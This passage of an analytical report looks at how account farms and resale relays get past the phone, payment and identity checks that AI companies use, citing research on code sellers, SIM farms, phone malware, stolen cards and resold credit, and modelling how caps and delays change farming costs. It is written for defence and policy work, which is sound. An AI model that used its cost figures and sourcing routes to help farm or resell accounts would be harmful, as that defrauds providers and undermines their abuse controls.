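K⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

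In an illustrative case, a phone number costs $0.30, each account adds $0.05 in costs that can't be shared, and each number can verify up to three accounts. An account farm that wants 30 accounts would pay 30 × $0.35 = $10.50 if it used a separate number for each, but 10 × $0.30 + 30 × $0.05 = $4.50 if it used each number for three accounts. A company that assumed each account cost $0.35 would overestimate the farm's costs by a factor of 2.3.

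The farm saves $6.00 whatever the unshared cost is, because the saving comes entirely from the 20 numbers it did not have to buy. A higher unshared cost makes that saving a smaller share of the total. As the number of accounts grows, the ratio of estimated to actual cost approaches (K + c)/(K/m + c), which never exceeds the cap m. With a cap of three, the estimate can be at most three times the actual cost, and it gets that high only if the unshared costs are negligible.

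Costs also rise in steps. The farm's 31st account needs a new number and costs $0.35, while the 32nd and 33rd reuse that number and cost $0.05 each. Anyone with a partly used number can therefore add an account for a seventh of what it costs with a new number.

An earlier version of Anthropic's page allowed only one Claude account per number. On these illustrative figures, raising the limit to three would have cut an account farm's costs by 57%. Maleki and colleagues study a similar change at Tor, an anonymous browsing network that in 2023 raised the number of its volunteer servers that can share an internet address from two to eight. They estimate from a model that this cut the cost of running a quarter of the servers in one important role by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a server. They do not claim that anyone took advantage of the change.

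### Three ways to raise the cost

A company that wants to make account farming more expensive can try to raise the price of phone numbers, lower the cap, or raise the costs that accounts cannot share. The table applies each change to the same illustrative farm of 30 accounts. The last column is what an honest user pays for one account divided by what the farm pays per account.

| Change | Farm's total | One honest account | Ratio |
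|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.50 | $0.35 | 2.3 |
| Number costs $0.30 more | $7.50 | $0.65 | 2.6 |
| Unshared cost rises by $0.10 | $7.50 | $0.45 | 1.8 |
| Cap of two per number | $6.00 | $0.35 | 1.75 |
| Cap of one per number | $10.50 | $0.35 | 1.0 |

Higher phone number prices hurt the farm, but it spreads each increase over three accounts, while an honest user with one account pays all of it. Raising a cost that can't be shared between accounts would take the same $3.00 from the farm while adding only a third as much to the honest user's cost. In practice, this would mean requiring something separate for each account, such as an identity document, which OpenAI accepts for only one account. Lowering the cap on accounts per number looks best, since a person with one account pays nothing extra.

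The comparison usually overstates the burden that expensive numbers place on honest users, because it assumes they have to buy one. Most people already own a number and verify for free. The cost would fall on people without an acceptable number, such as someone who has only a VoIP line.

Raising the price of phone numbers is most unfair when honest users and account farms buy different things. Maleki and colleagues show this with prices from Google's 2014 study of phone-verified accounts. A single code cost 14 cents and verified one account, while a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and, they assume, could verify five. Someone who needs one account buys a code, and an account farm buys SIM cards. If codes become a cent more expensive, the one-account user pays a cent more and the farm pays nothing more. At the higher SIM price, this raises the overestimate from 1.62 to 1.74. If SIM cards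 become a cent more expensive instead, a farm with 60 accounts pays 12 cents more and the one-account user pays nothing more.

Refusing VoIP numbers may have a similar effect. The rule is still useful because it closes off the cheapest source of numbers, but once account farms have moved to SIM cards, it mostly burdens honest people who use VoIP.

Lower caps can also block legitimate users, because families share phones and some people keep separate accounts for work and home. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same device, although it allows a limit on the total to prevent large-scale fraud. A cap of three looks like a similar compromise. To enforce any cap, the company must also keep a reliable record of which accounts used which number, and recycled numbers make that record less accurate.

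### Estimates from published prices

At 2014 prices, assuming one code per account overstates an account farm's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, depending on the SIM price. Verifying 60 accounts with separate codes would cost $8.74, including about half a cent per account for an email address and a human-solved CAPTCHA, which accounts don't share. With shared SIM cards, it would cost $5.38 at the higher SIM price and $2.02 at the lower.

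The prices of finished accounts are consistent with this. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts in the 2014 study sold for 8.5 cents each, while verifying each account with a separate code would have cost 14.6 cents. Sellers could hardly have made money at that price unless they shared numbers between accounts or had a cheaper source, such as free VoIP numbers, which the model does not include.

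At the higher SIM price, a cap of three accounts per number is low enough to remove the advantage of sharing, because a 42-cent SIM card shared by three accounts costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code. At the lower SIM price, only a cap of one works, and a cap of three would leave the estimate about 2.8 times too high. When Maleki and colleagues substitute a recent US code price, the cap has to be one at either SIM price. By that standard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps are too loose for US numbers, and Anthropic's old cap was low enough.

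Companies should not necessarily return to a cap of one account per number. A cap of three still cuts the number of accounts on a SIM card good for seven by more than half, and the companies may have decided that the remaining abuse costs them less than turning away families. In the example, a cap of one raises the price of an account from 15 cents to 35. The extra 20 cents might make it unprofitable to collect free allowances, but it would hardly deter someone trying to distill a frontier model. At the higher SIM price, reducing the overestimate to 1.2 through unshared costs alone would require a company to raise those costs from half a cent to about 20 cents per account, making an honest account 2.3 times as expensive.

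The 1.6-to-4.3 range shows that the error can be large, but it is not a good estimate of what it costs to farm Claude or ChatGPT accounts today. The original prices are more than a decade old, and the update combines a recent code price with old SIM prices. The assumption of five accounts per SIM card comes from Google's finding that 58% of abusive accounts were tied to phone numbers with at least five accounts. Five is therefore a lower bound on what farms managed, and is little guide to the limits AI companies now set.

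The model also counts only the accounts that a number supports at one time, not those it supports one after another. That could matter a lot for AI accounts. OpenAI generally releases a number 30 days after its holder deletes a ChatGPT account, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for a violation, and carriers reassign old numbers to new subscribers. The same number can also verify accounts at many unrelated companies, each with its own cap, but the model covers only one company at a time. Because of these two omissions, the real cost per account is probably lower than in the model.

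Bans raise the cost of each usable account, but the model assumes that the company accepts every account and that detection costs the farm nothing. If the company bans half of a farm's accounts within a day, each surviving account costs twice as much, and the banned ones may still take up places on their numbers. Sharing a number also makes detection easier, since three accounts on one SIM card are obviously connected. An account farm may therefore pay for more numbers than the cap requires.

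## The market for phone verification codes

An account farm can rent a phone number from a code seller each time it needs a code, often for less than 30 cents. Code sellers get their numbers from SIM farms, VoIP providers and phones infected with malware. Public websites that display incoming texts are free but much less useful.

### Where the numbers come from

*SMS PVA* (Dong, Flores and colleagues, 2022), a report for the security company Trend Micro, traces the trade to ordinary phone users who sold their codes for a small fee. Some sellers then bought cheap handsets and connected them to a computer. In the 2010s they moved to SIM banks, devices that each hold 20 to 300 SIM cards and let a computer read the texts sent to any of them.

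The operator of a SIM farm pays for equipment, SIM cards and mobile service, and may struggle to get enough cards in a country such as Singapore, where carriers ask for proof of identity for every one. From around 2018, Trend Micro saw criminals avoid these costs and identity checks by infecting other people's Android phones. The phone's owner has already bought the SIM card, shown any identity document the law requires and paid the bill.

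Dong and colleagues linked one code seller to malware of this kind. The malware checks each incoming text against patterns that its operator supplies, such as the wording of one company's verification message. It forwards the texts that match and hides them from the phone's owner. Other texts arrive as normal, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. Most of the infected phones were budget models from a few manufacturers, and the researchers suspected that some were sold with the malware already installed. Trend Micro, whose monitoring covers only some of the world's phones, found 47,357 infected devices in Indonesia, 16,157 in Russia and 11,196 in Thailand.

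The researchers looked up a small sample of the seller's numbers on WhatsApp and Telegram. Most had one account that seemed to belong to the phone's owner and another with a very different profile. An owner who later signs up with an AI company could similarly find that strangers have already opened as many accounts as the company allows for that number.

Some public websites list phone numbers and display every text that arrives, so a visitor can enter one of the numbers at sign-up and read the code off the page. This is free, but an AI company can copy the list and block every number on it. Other visitors can also read any later codes, which might let them into the account.

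### What a code seller adds

A code seller's customer chooses a company and, if it matters, a country. The seller reserves a number that none of its customers has used at that company, waits for the text and passes on the code. The seller that Trend Micro studied released an unused number after five minutes and never supplied the same number twice for the same company, though it could reuse the number for other companies. Software can place the orders, so an account farm doesn't need a person to handle each code.

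Selling single codes also lets a seller earn from the same SIM card many times. Anton Dek, who co-led a University of Cambridge study of the market, explains in the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from codes for popular platforms, such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest. An extra code for an AI company may therefore cost a seller almost nothing.

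VoIP filters stop only part of this supply, because numbers on real SIM cards still pass. Many platforms have learned to block what Dek calls virtual numbers. These come from firms that provide messaging for businesses or connections for devices, and they often carry data that identifies the provider.

A number on an infected phone is even harder to detect. It belongs to a real subscriber who may have held it for years and uses it every day, so even the carrier's records would probably show nothing unusual. Blocklists don't help much either, because by the time a company connects the number to abuse, the seller has stopped using it with that company. Companies can also compare the number's country with the location of the user's internet connection, but Dong and colleagues found that buyers often used proxies or VPNs to make the two match.

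People who rent a number soon lose access to it, so Dong and colleagues recommend that companies verify numbers again from time to time. Requiring a second code a month after sign-up would catch many buyers of single codes, but not account farms that run their own SIM cards. The check would also lock out honest people who had changed their number, unless the company gave them another way to prove who they were.

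### Google accounts in 2013 and 2014

The most detailed study of what happens when a company tightens its phone checks, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, dates from 2014. Google gave Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse. The researchers also tracked the prices of 14 merchants and bought 4,695 accounts over ten months.

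Researchers bought an initial 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven merchants, and every one worked on delivery. Google disabled 68% of them within a month. Phone-verified Google accounts cost between $85 and $500 per thousand, while accounts without phone verification cost $8 per thousand for Yahoo and $5 for Mail.ru. The comparison mixes different companies, but it suggests that even a weak phone check made accounts at least ten times as expensive. Price also reflected quality, so the cheapest accounts weren't necessarily the best value.

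The market price of Google accounts fell by 30–40% during the study, although accounts that sold for more than $150 per thousand held their price. Merchants had found that they could combine free VoIP services to get 25 Google accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. Between October and January, this method produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Google still required phone verification, but passing it had become almost free.

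In January, Google blocked the VoIP numbers that merchants were getting this way. It also limited all other known VoIP numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices then returned to roughly their earlier level. Of another 2,478 accounts that the researchers bought in April, 12% used the previously dominant VoIP carrier, down from 80%. Some merchants had switched to VoIP services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

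This is good evidence that the kinds of phone numbers a company accepts affect the price of an account. It isn't conclusive, because it is a single episode with no comparison group, and something else could have moved prices at the same time. The recovery was also modest, since it undid the damage from one loophole but merchants kept selling accounts. Thomas and colleagues suggested that companies monitor market prices, because a sudden fall can be an early warning that sellers have found a way around verification.

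Google had good reason to treat carriers differently, since half of the abusive accounts came from just ten of the more than 1,000 carriers involved. Only 41% of registrations from the worst, a VoIP carrier, were legitimate, compared with 91% to 99% from each of the next seven. Blocking any of those seven would have shut out at least ten honest users for each abusive one. Allowing only one account per number from suspicious carriers makes account farms buy more numbers and still lets most honest customers in.

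The study also shows that merchants typically had access to their numbers for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month or more. A repeat check even a day later would have failed for many of the merchants' accounts.

### Public inboxes

Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) studied the free part of the market by monitoring 17,141 disposable phone numbers on 29 public websites for 12 months. They collected about 71 million texts, or about 4,100 per number. Nearly 80% of the texts contained a verification code or a single-use link, so people were using the sites mostly to open accounts or log in to them.

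The texts don't show why people wanted the accounts. The researchers recognise that some users of these sites simply don't want to give a company their phone number, and that others are committing fraud.

Public numbers can supply only a limited number of AI accounts. If an AI company allows three accounts per number, all 17,141 numbers could support about 51,000 of its accounts at once. This assumes the company blocks none of the numbers, although the list is public. The numbers could help someone who wants one extra free account, but they are a poor basis for an account farm.

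### How the Cambridge index measures prices

The largest source of current prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which Dek and colleagues introduced in *Science* in December 2025. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the index tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

COTSI's *Methodology* identifies 17 code sellers and ranks them by web traffic between March and May 2023. Its figures show a concentrated market, in which the largest seller had about 44% of the traffic and the top three together had three quarters. Web traffic is only a rough guide to sales, however, because a large customer may order through software and rarely visit the site.

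The researchers narrowed the ten largest sellers to those that published prices and stock through an API, preferably without a login or paywall, and whose codes seemed comparable in quality. A script collects the data. The methodology lists five sellers, while the university's account describes four in use at any one time and others in reserve. The selection criteria tend to exclude sellers that keep their prices private, which may include suppliers of more expensive or more reliable codes.

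"Stock" means the number of verifications that sellers list as available for a given platform and country. The index weights its average price by stock. If one seller lists 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another lists 1,000 at 50 cents, the weighted average is 14 cents, while the simple average is 30 cents. The weighted average is closer to what most listed codes cost, but it can hide a small supply of better codes at a higher price.

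Stock is much harder to interpret than price. It counts offers, and a seller can list a million codes without selling any of them. A SIM card that works for 300 platforms may also appear in the stock of all 300, so adding up the platforms would count it 300 times. The researchers suspected several sellers of reselling other sellers' codes, which could add more double counting. The millions of verifications that Cambridge reports in stock for the UK and the US could therefore come from far fewer SIM cards.

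A listed code may also fail. When Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards. If a buyer had to pay for every attempt, a 10-cent code that worked 21% of the time would cost 48 cents per verified account, compared with 11 cents at 90%. Some platforms also ban the internet address used in a failed registration, which adds to the cost of using unreliable codes.

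The index measures the price of passing a check once, but the resulting account may not last. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, considered its method for measuring that price to be sound.

### Prices by platform and country

The study used data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The table shows average prices from the university and from blue News' *What does a bot army cost?* (2025).

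| Platform, all countries | Price per code | Country, all platforms | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | Turkey | $2.54 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | Malta | $2.18 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United States | $0.26 |
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| | | Russia | $0.08 |

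WhatsApp codes cost about 13 times as much as Facebook codes, even though the same SIM card can receive both. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told Reuters that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly. Another reason is that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a buyer who wants to look local needs a local number, while a Facebook account can use a number from almost anywhere. Differences within a single country can be even larger: in December 2025, Reuters found that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X.

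The researchers found that codes cost more in countries where SIM cards cost more. They attribute the high price of codes in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. They infer that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation.

The inference is reasonable, but the prices alone don't fully support it. Japan and Australia have both expensive SIM cards and strict ID rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Higher prices in one country may also just lead buyers to use numbers from another, at least on platforms that accept foreign numbers. Malware could weaken the effect of ID rules too, because an infected phone contains a card that someone else has already registered. Indonesian numbers were among the cheapest in the index, at 10 cents or less, and Indonesia also had by far the most infected phones in Trend Micro's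 data. The two may be connected, but the data come from different years and don't show which numbers came from infected phones.

The sellers dispute that all their customers are manipulators. One told Reuters that it operated legally and served testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. The index records only what sellers offer, so it can't show who their customers are. The price of Facebook codes could fall because demand has dropped, because sellers have found cheaper SIM cards, or because Facebook's checks have become easier to pass.

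### Prices before elections

The researchers also looked for signs of political demand by examining prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. The average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for the other six platforms, which included Facebook, Instagram and X.

Cambridge's explanation is that influence operations need local numbers for messaging apps, where voters can see the country code, but can use foreign ones elsewhere. Prices rose only on the two platforms that show the number, which fits this explanation well. However, nobody observed the buyers. Scammers or commercial marketers might also be busier before an election, and a crackdown on SIM cards could raise prices by reducing supply.

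The increases are also small in money terms. At average prices, a 12% increase adds about 11 cents to a Telegram code, and a 15% increase adds about 15 cents to a WhatsApp code. The increases may be a useful sign of unusual activity, but they would hardly deter anyone paying for a political campaign.

### What is known about AI accounts

The index covers OpenAI, which COTSI's methodology groups with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. This shows that sellers offer codes for OpenAI as a separate product. Neither the methodology nor the university's summary of the results gives a price or stock figure for OpenAI in any country, and neither mentions Anthropic, Claude or Gemini. Codes for them may still be sold, because the methodology names only a few of the 546 platforms the index covered when it launched in July 2024.

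Google is the closest substitute, because developers reach Gemini through an ordinary Google account. The researchers treat Google, YouTube and Gmail as one platform. On 23 December 2025, a code for that platform from a Malaysian number cost 5 cents, according to a press report reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025). The average across all platforms in Malaysia was 40 cents. A code alone may not give full access to Gemini, since Google may put developers through further checks.

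Codes for ChatGPT and Claude may also be cheap, because other people can't see the phone number on an AI account, so a buyer can choose the cheapest country that the company accepts. Anthropic refuses numbers from unsupported countries, but it accepts numbers from the UK, where codes averaged 10 cents across all platforms. Prices could be higher for AI accounts because the ban on VoIP numbers removes the cheapest supply, and buyers may value access to a frontier model more than another social media account. Based on prices for other platforms, a code from a British or American number might cost 10 to 30 cents, but this is a guess.

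Verification codes could cost several times as much and still be a minor expense for a large operation. At the US average of 26 cents each, codes for 10,000 accounts would cost $2,600. If only 21% of codes worked and the buyer paid for every attempt, the total would be about $12,400.

Cheap codes can also remove the incentive to share numbers. At the UK code price and the higher SIM price that Maleki and colleagues use, a code costs 10 cents, while a SIM card shared by three accounts costs 14 cents per account. A farm limited to three accounts per number might therefore rent a separate number for each account, so that no shared number connects them. A code seller might still sell the same number to someone else for use with the same AI company, which would link the accounts of two unrelated buyers.

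The demand for AI accounts is better documented than the price of codes for them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in unofficial access to frontier models, driven by regional restrictions and the cost of official access. Neither that study nor the White House memo on distillation shows how the accounts involved passed their phone checks. Their operators may have rented codes, run their own SIM farms or bought already verified accounts. Trend Micro found that the infected phones' numbers had been used mostly for the messaging apps LINE and WeChat, but it published its report months before ChatGPT's release.

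Free offers can quickly create a large demand for codes. In December 2018, Starbucks China offered new users of its app a free drink worth about $5 to $6. Dong and colleagues report that a criminal group bought verification codes and registered more than 400,000 accounts on the first day, then sold the coupons at a discount. The drinks would have cost at least $2 million at full price, so the group could have made a profit even if it paid a dollar per code, depending on the discount. An AI company that gives every new account free credits creates the same incentive if people can resell what the credits buy.

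## Payment checks, free credits and stolen cards

Payment cards are usually harder to get in bulk than phone numbers, so some AI companies require one even for a free trial. With a card on file, the company can charge the customer later and learn a little about them. Requiring a card does much less to stop someone who has a stolen one, and free credit can make opening accounts profitable even when each one costs money.

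### What a company learns from a card

When a customer enters a card, the AI company's payment processor asks the bank that issued it to approve a charge, sometimes for a token amount. Approval shows that the card exists and the bank will accept a charge at that moment. The first digits of the card number identify the bank, and usually the card's country and type. In some countries the processor can also ask whether the billing address matches the bank's records. A match shows only that the customer knows the cardholder's address, and people who steal card details often get the address too.

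Prepaid, virtual and foreign cards make the check weaker. People can often buy prepaid cards without the checks that come with a bank account, and the balance may run out before the first bill. A virtual card is a number that a bank or payment app generates for online purchases. One person can hold many of them, so a limit of one trial per card is much looser than one trial per person. If the card comes from a foreign bank, the bank may not answer address queries, and the user may not be in that country. Companies can't refuse all these cards without turning away honest customers.

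A processor that serves many businesses knows more about a card than any one of them. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, by Lin and Wang, describes a fraud tool sold by their employer, the payment company Stripe. The tool uses a card's history across Stripe's customers, such as whether earlier trials turned into paid subscriptions and whether charges failed. It can also detect brands of virtual card and newly created email domains. This kind of check is closer to a credit history than to an identity check. It is presumably least useful for a card that nobody has used before.

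### Stolen cards and unpaid bills

A stolen card can pass a payment check because the card is genuine. The cardholder may not notice the charge for weeks. When they dispute it, the bank takes the money back, and the AI company usually bears the loss. By then the company has paid for the computing, and it can't take back the model's answers. Stripe reports that fraudsters also spread charges to stolen cards across several accounts to keep going longer.

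Some customers use their own cards but never pay the final bill. Companies can prevent this by selling credit in advance, as Google does for some Gemini developers. But prepayment doesn't prevent losses from stolen cards, because a cardholder can dispute a prepayment too. A company can ask the bank to have the cardholder confirm a purchase, for example in the bank's app. That stops most thieves who have only the card details, but some honest customers give up at the extra step.

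Fortune (2026) describes a more unusual solution, where customers pay for AI services in real time with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Stripe is backing one such system, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has developed another. Customers couldn't leave a bill unpaid, and stablecoin payments are hard to reverse. But the AI company would probably learn even less about who was paying.

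### Accounts taken over from real users

Thieves can also avoid sign-up checks by taking over an existing account. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that malware on customers' computers copied the cookies that kept them signed in to Claude. An attacker with a copied cookie needs neither the password nor a second sign-in step. The attackers used up victims' allowances and could buy extra usage with saved cards. Anthropic signed the affected users out, deleted their saved cards and refunded the extra charges it linked to the thefts.

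A better payment check might stop someone from opening an account with a stolen card. Stricter sign-up checks wouldn't prevent the theft of an existing account, because its real owner has already passed them. Stricter checks might even make stolen accounts more valuable, since each would come with a verified phone number and perhaps a verified passport.

Some sellers distinguish between accounts they created and accounts they hacked. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, describes a seller who offered an account with an AI video service for $40. The seller claimed that a "created" account was better than a hacked one because the service was less likely to shut it down. That is plausible, since the owner of a hacked account may complain. But this seller had a history of cheating customers and falsely promised that the trial would become a paid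 membership.

Nobody has published how many fraudulent AI accounts depend on stolen cards. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. The article mentions stolen card data and hijacked accounts for sale on underground markets, but not how much either contributes to those numbers.

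### When free credit is worth more than the account costs

Suppose an AI company gives each new account a credit of V dollars, and an account farm can resell the usage for a fraction r of its official price. If a share s of the accounts survive long enough to spend the credit, and each account costs k to open, the farm's average profit per account is

srV − k.

In an illustrative case, the farm pays 26 cents for a code, which is the average US price in the Cambridge index, and 5 cents for an email address and other small items. It resells usage at 10% of the official price. In the delayed cases below, the company waits a month before releasing the credit and closes 68% of the farm's accounts during that month, the same share of purchased accounts that Google disabled within a month in the 2014 study.

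| Credit for each new account | Average income | Profit after $0.31 in costs |
|---|---|---|
| $5, available immediately | $0.50 | $0.19 |
| $5, after a month | $0.16 | −$0.15 |
| $2, available immediately | $0.20 | −$0.11 |
| $100, available immediately | $10.00 | $9.69 |
| $100, after a month | $3.20 | $2.89 |

The company can make a $5 credit unprofitable for the farm either by delaying it a month or by cutting it to $2. The farm breaks even at $3.10 if it can spend the credit immediately, and at about $9.70 if it has to wait.

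With a $100 credit, though, the farm would make money if just over 3% of its accounts survived, so neither a phone check nor a month's delay would be enough to deter it. A card requirement would help only if it added more than $9.69 to the cost of each account, or $2.89 if combined with the month's delay. A prepaid or virtual card that the farm can reuse elsewhere might not cost that much.

These figures assume the farm resells the credit. Someone who uses it personally can gain more, up to the full official price if they would otherwise have paid that. Discounts create a similar incentive, because a person who qualifies for a discounted subscription can resell it at a profit for less than the normal price.

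Delays and cuts also make an offer less attractive to honest newcomers, which hurts a company that relies on trials to find customers. Stripe's *Free trial abuse*, a guide for software companies, recommends restricting the most valuable features during a trial. That may be a better compromise, since a newcomer can still try the product while a reseller gets less to sell.

### Resold cloud credit

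In the summer of 2026, Okta found a relay whose business resembled the $100 case. It resold access to Claude at 5–15% of the official price, depending on the model, and said on its website that its pooled accounts held promotional credit from Amazon's cloud service. Amazon was offering new customers $100 in credit and up to another $100 for completing certain activities. At the relay's prices, $100 of credit would bring in $5 to $15.

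A configuration error revealed that the reseller had 881 users, 872 of them listed as active. The service had attracted customers, but the count doesn't measure how much they used it. Since 99% of users were listed as active, "active" may just mean that the reseller hadn't closed their accounts. Okta thought fraudulent registrations probably supplied the cloud accounts, but its evidence for the source of the credit was mainly the reseller's own description.

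A second reseller, which had nearly 970 users according to The Hacker News, claimed to use credit meant for start-ups. An example in its documentation contained an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud, but Okta found no such identifier when it tested the service. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. At 10% of the official price, a reseller could sell a $350,000 grant for $35,000, as much as it would get for 3,500 accounts with $100 of credit each.

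Okta's shorter summary, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, attributes the supply of credit to large numbers of bots that register fake accounts, but the full report doesn't document bots at either reseller. Bots are an especially doubtful explanation for start-up credit, because companies have to apply for it. A real start-up could also be selling credit it didn't need, and a buyer couldn't tell the difference.

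Okta did find signs of automated registration at the AI video company, where it logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. It gives the period as one month in one account of the case and three years in another. Okta recommends that companies require passkeys, which are sign-in secrets stored on a user's device, and says it hasn't yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because few services require passkeys at sign-up. Okta also sells software that lets services require them.

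Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own programmes. In its February 2026 report on distillation campaigns, it said people most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations to set up fraudulent accounts. It said it had strengthened verification for these routes, but gave no figures. All three offer something extra to people with a particular status, and a card or phone number doesn't show that someone is a student or researcher.

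### Trial abuse in Stripe's data

Most available figures on trial abuse at AI companies come from Stripe. It processes payments for many of them, so it can see patterns that a single company would miss, but it also sells a tool to stop the abuse. Lin and Wang report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials across its network in February 2026 as in November 2025. AI start-ups that offered trials, self-service sign-up and direct API access faced ten times as much attempted abuse as AI companies selling to large businesses.

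In its first two months, the tool blocked more than 550,000 trials at four fast-growing AI companies, which Stripe estimates saved them $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, or roughly 26 times the cost of opening an account in the illustrative case. The estimate depends on the tool correctly identifying abusive trials. Stripe's *Abuse prevention*, a product page, advertises 95% precision, which would mean that about 27,500 of the 550,000 blocked trials were legitimate.

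Stripe has been less consistent about how common the abuse is. It has linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people who open multiple accounts, but a Stripe speaker put the share at about 7% in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*. The product page instead uses the one-in-six figure for registrations by bad actors Stripe already knew. The figures may reflect different measures or periods. All of them count sign-ups, so one person who tries a thousand times can greatly raise the total.

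The same applies to the 3.3 million risky sign-ups that Stripe blocked in one month for eight AI businesses, a figure from Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*.

Stripe also told Fortune about a client whose conversion rate rose from one in 25 potential customers to one in three after it blocked fraudulent accounts. If the client lost no paying customers, it must have turned away about 88% of its sign-ups. Stripe chose to publicise this case, so it is a poor guide to the typical AI company, but it does show how badly abuse can distort a company's estimate of demand for its product.

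### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed a much larger sum in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing. It estimated that customers who broke its terms provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The newspaper Vedomosti calculated this as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion from January to September, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*.

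This figure is not an estimate of fraud, because the violations include unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries. Someone in Russia who pays for Claude with their own foreign card would count. The figure also largely misses abuse of free credit, which brings in little or no revenue, and it covers only customers whom Anthropic had identified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). It is still good evidence that requiring a working payment method does little to keep out customers whom Anthropic doesn't want to serve.

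Anthropic said that finding and blocking violators takes time, and that it keeps receiving their payments until it blocks them. It tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October. It also warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Companies have less financial reason to look for paying resellers than for people abusing free trials, because stopping trial abuse saves money while banning a reseller loses revenue.

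The filing's other warnings are less specific. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that customer verification varies with how people reach its models. This is consistent with the resale of cloud credit, where Amazon or Google signs up the customer. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, adds that Anthropic admitted third parties had circumvented its controls. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, although companies also list many risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

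## How farmed accounts are pooled and resold

People can use a farmed account without opening one themselves by paying a relay, which keeps a pool of accounts and sends each customer's requests through whichever account it chooses. Most known relays serve customers in China, where people call the relays transfer stations.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains how relays work. The customer sets their programming software to contact the relay's server, which is outside China, instead of Anthropic's, and pays in Chinese currency through an ordinary payment app. They therefore need no foreign card or VPN.

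### The supply chain

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes relays as the middle of a supply chain. Upstream, account merchants register Anthropic accounts in bulk or acquire them from others. Code sellers provide the phone numbers, and card merchants and proxy networks make it possible to pay foreign bills from inside China. Some specialists search Anthropic's software for ways around sign-in and for changes in how it detects abuse, while others recruit people to pass identity checks.

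The relay's operator takes payments, spreads requests across a pool of accounts, and tries to replace them before Anthropic flags them. Customers include individual programmers, firms, developers who build the model into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale. People who use those products may not know that a relay is involved.

Qian relies partly on informal conversations, which outsiders can't check. Lenhard's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (2026) also describes a mature market, with price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that runs a daily lottery for API keys. However, the programmer Willison (2026) notes that Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese forum thread.

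According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants handle only one or two links. This makes the market hard to shut down. If Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the relay can buy more. If the relay closes, the account merchants can sell to its competitors, and customers can switch by changing a setting. Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

Starting a relay is also cheap because the software is free. *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, identified 17 relays and found that 11 ran on open-source programs that spread requests across a set of accounts. These programs have legitimate uses, so removing them would hurt many honest developers.

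Reporting a relay to the companies that host it may achieve little. Okta told Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic, about the relay that pooled promotional cloud credit. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the relay's website, but by mid-July 2026 it had declined to act against a second domain the relay used.

Individual relays often don't last long. Four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, but this doesn't show whether the customers found another relay.

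The chain may still have weak points. If a few account merchants supply most relays, closing one merchant would disrupt the trade much more than closing a relay, but nobody outside the trade seems to have mapped which merchants supply which relays. The market for phone codes is fairly concentrated, so disrupting a large code seller might affect many relays.

### Why the buyer never faces an identity check

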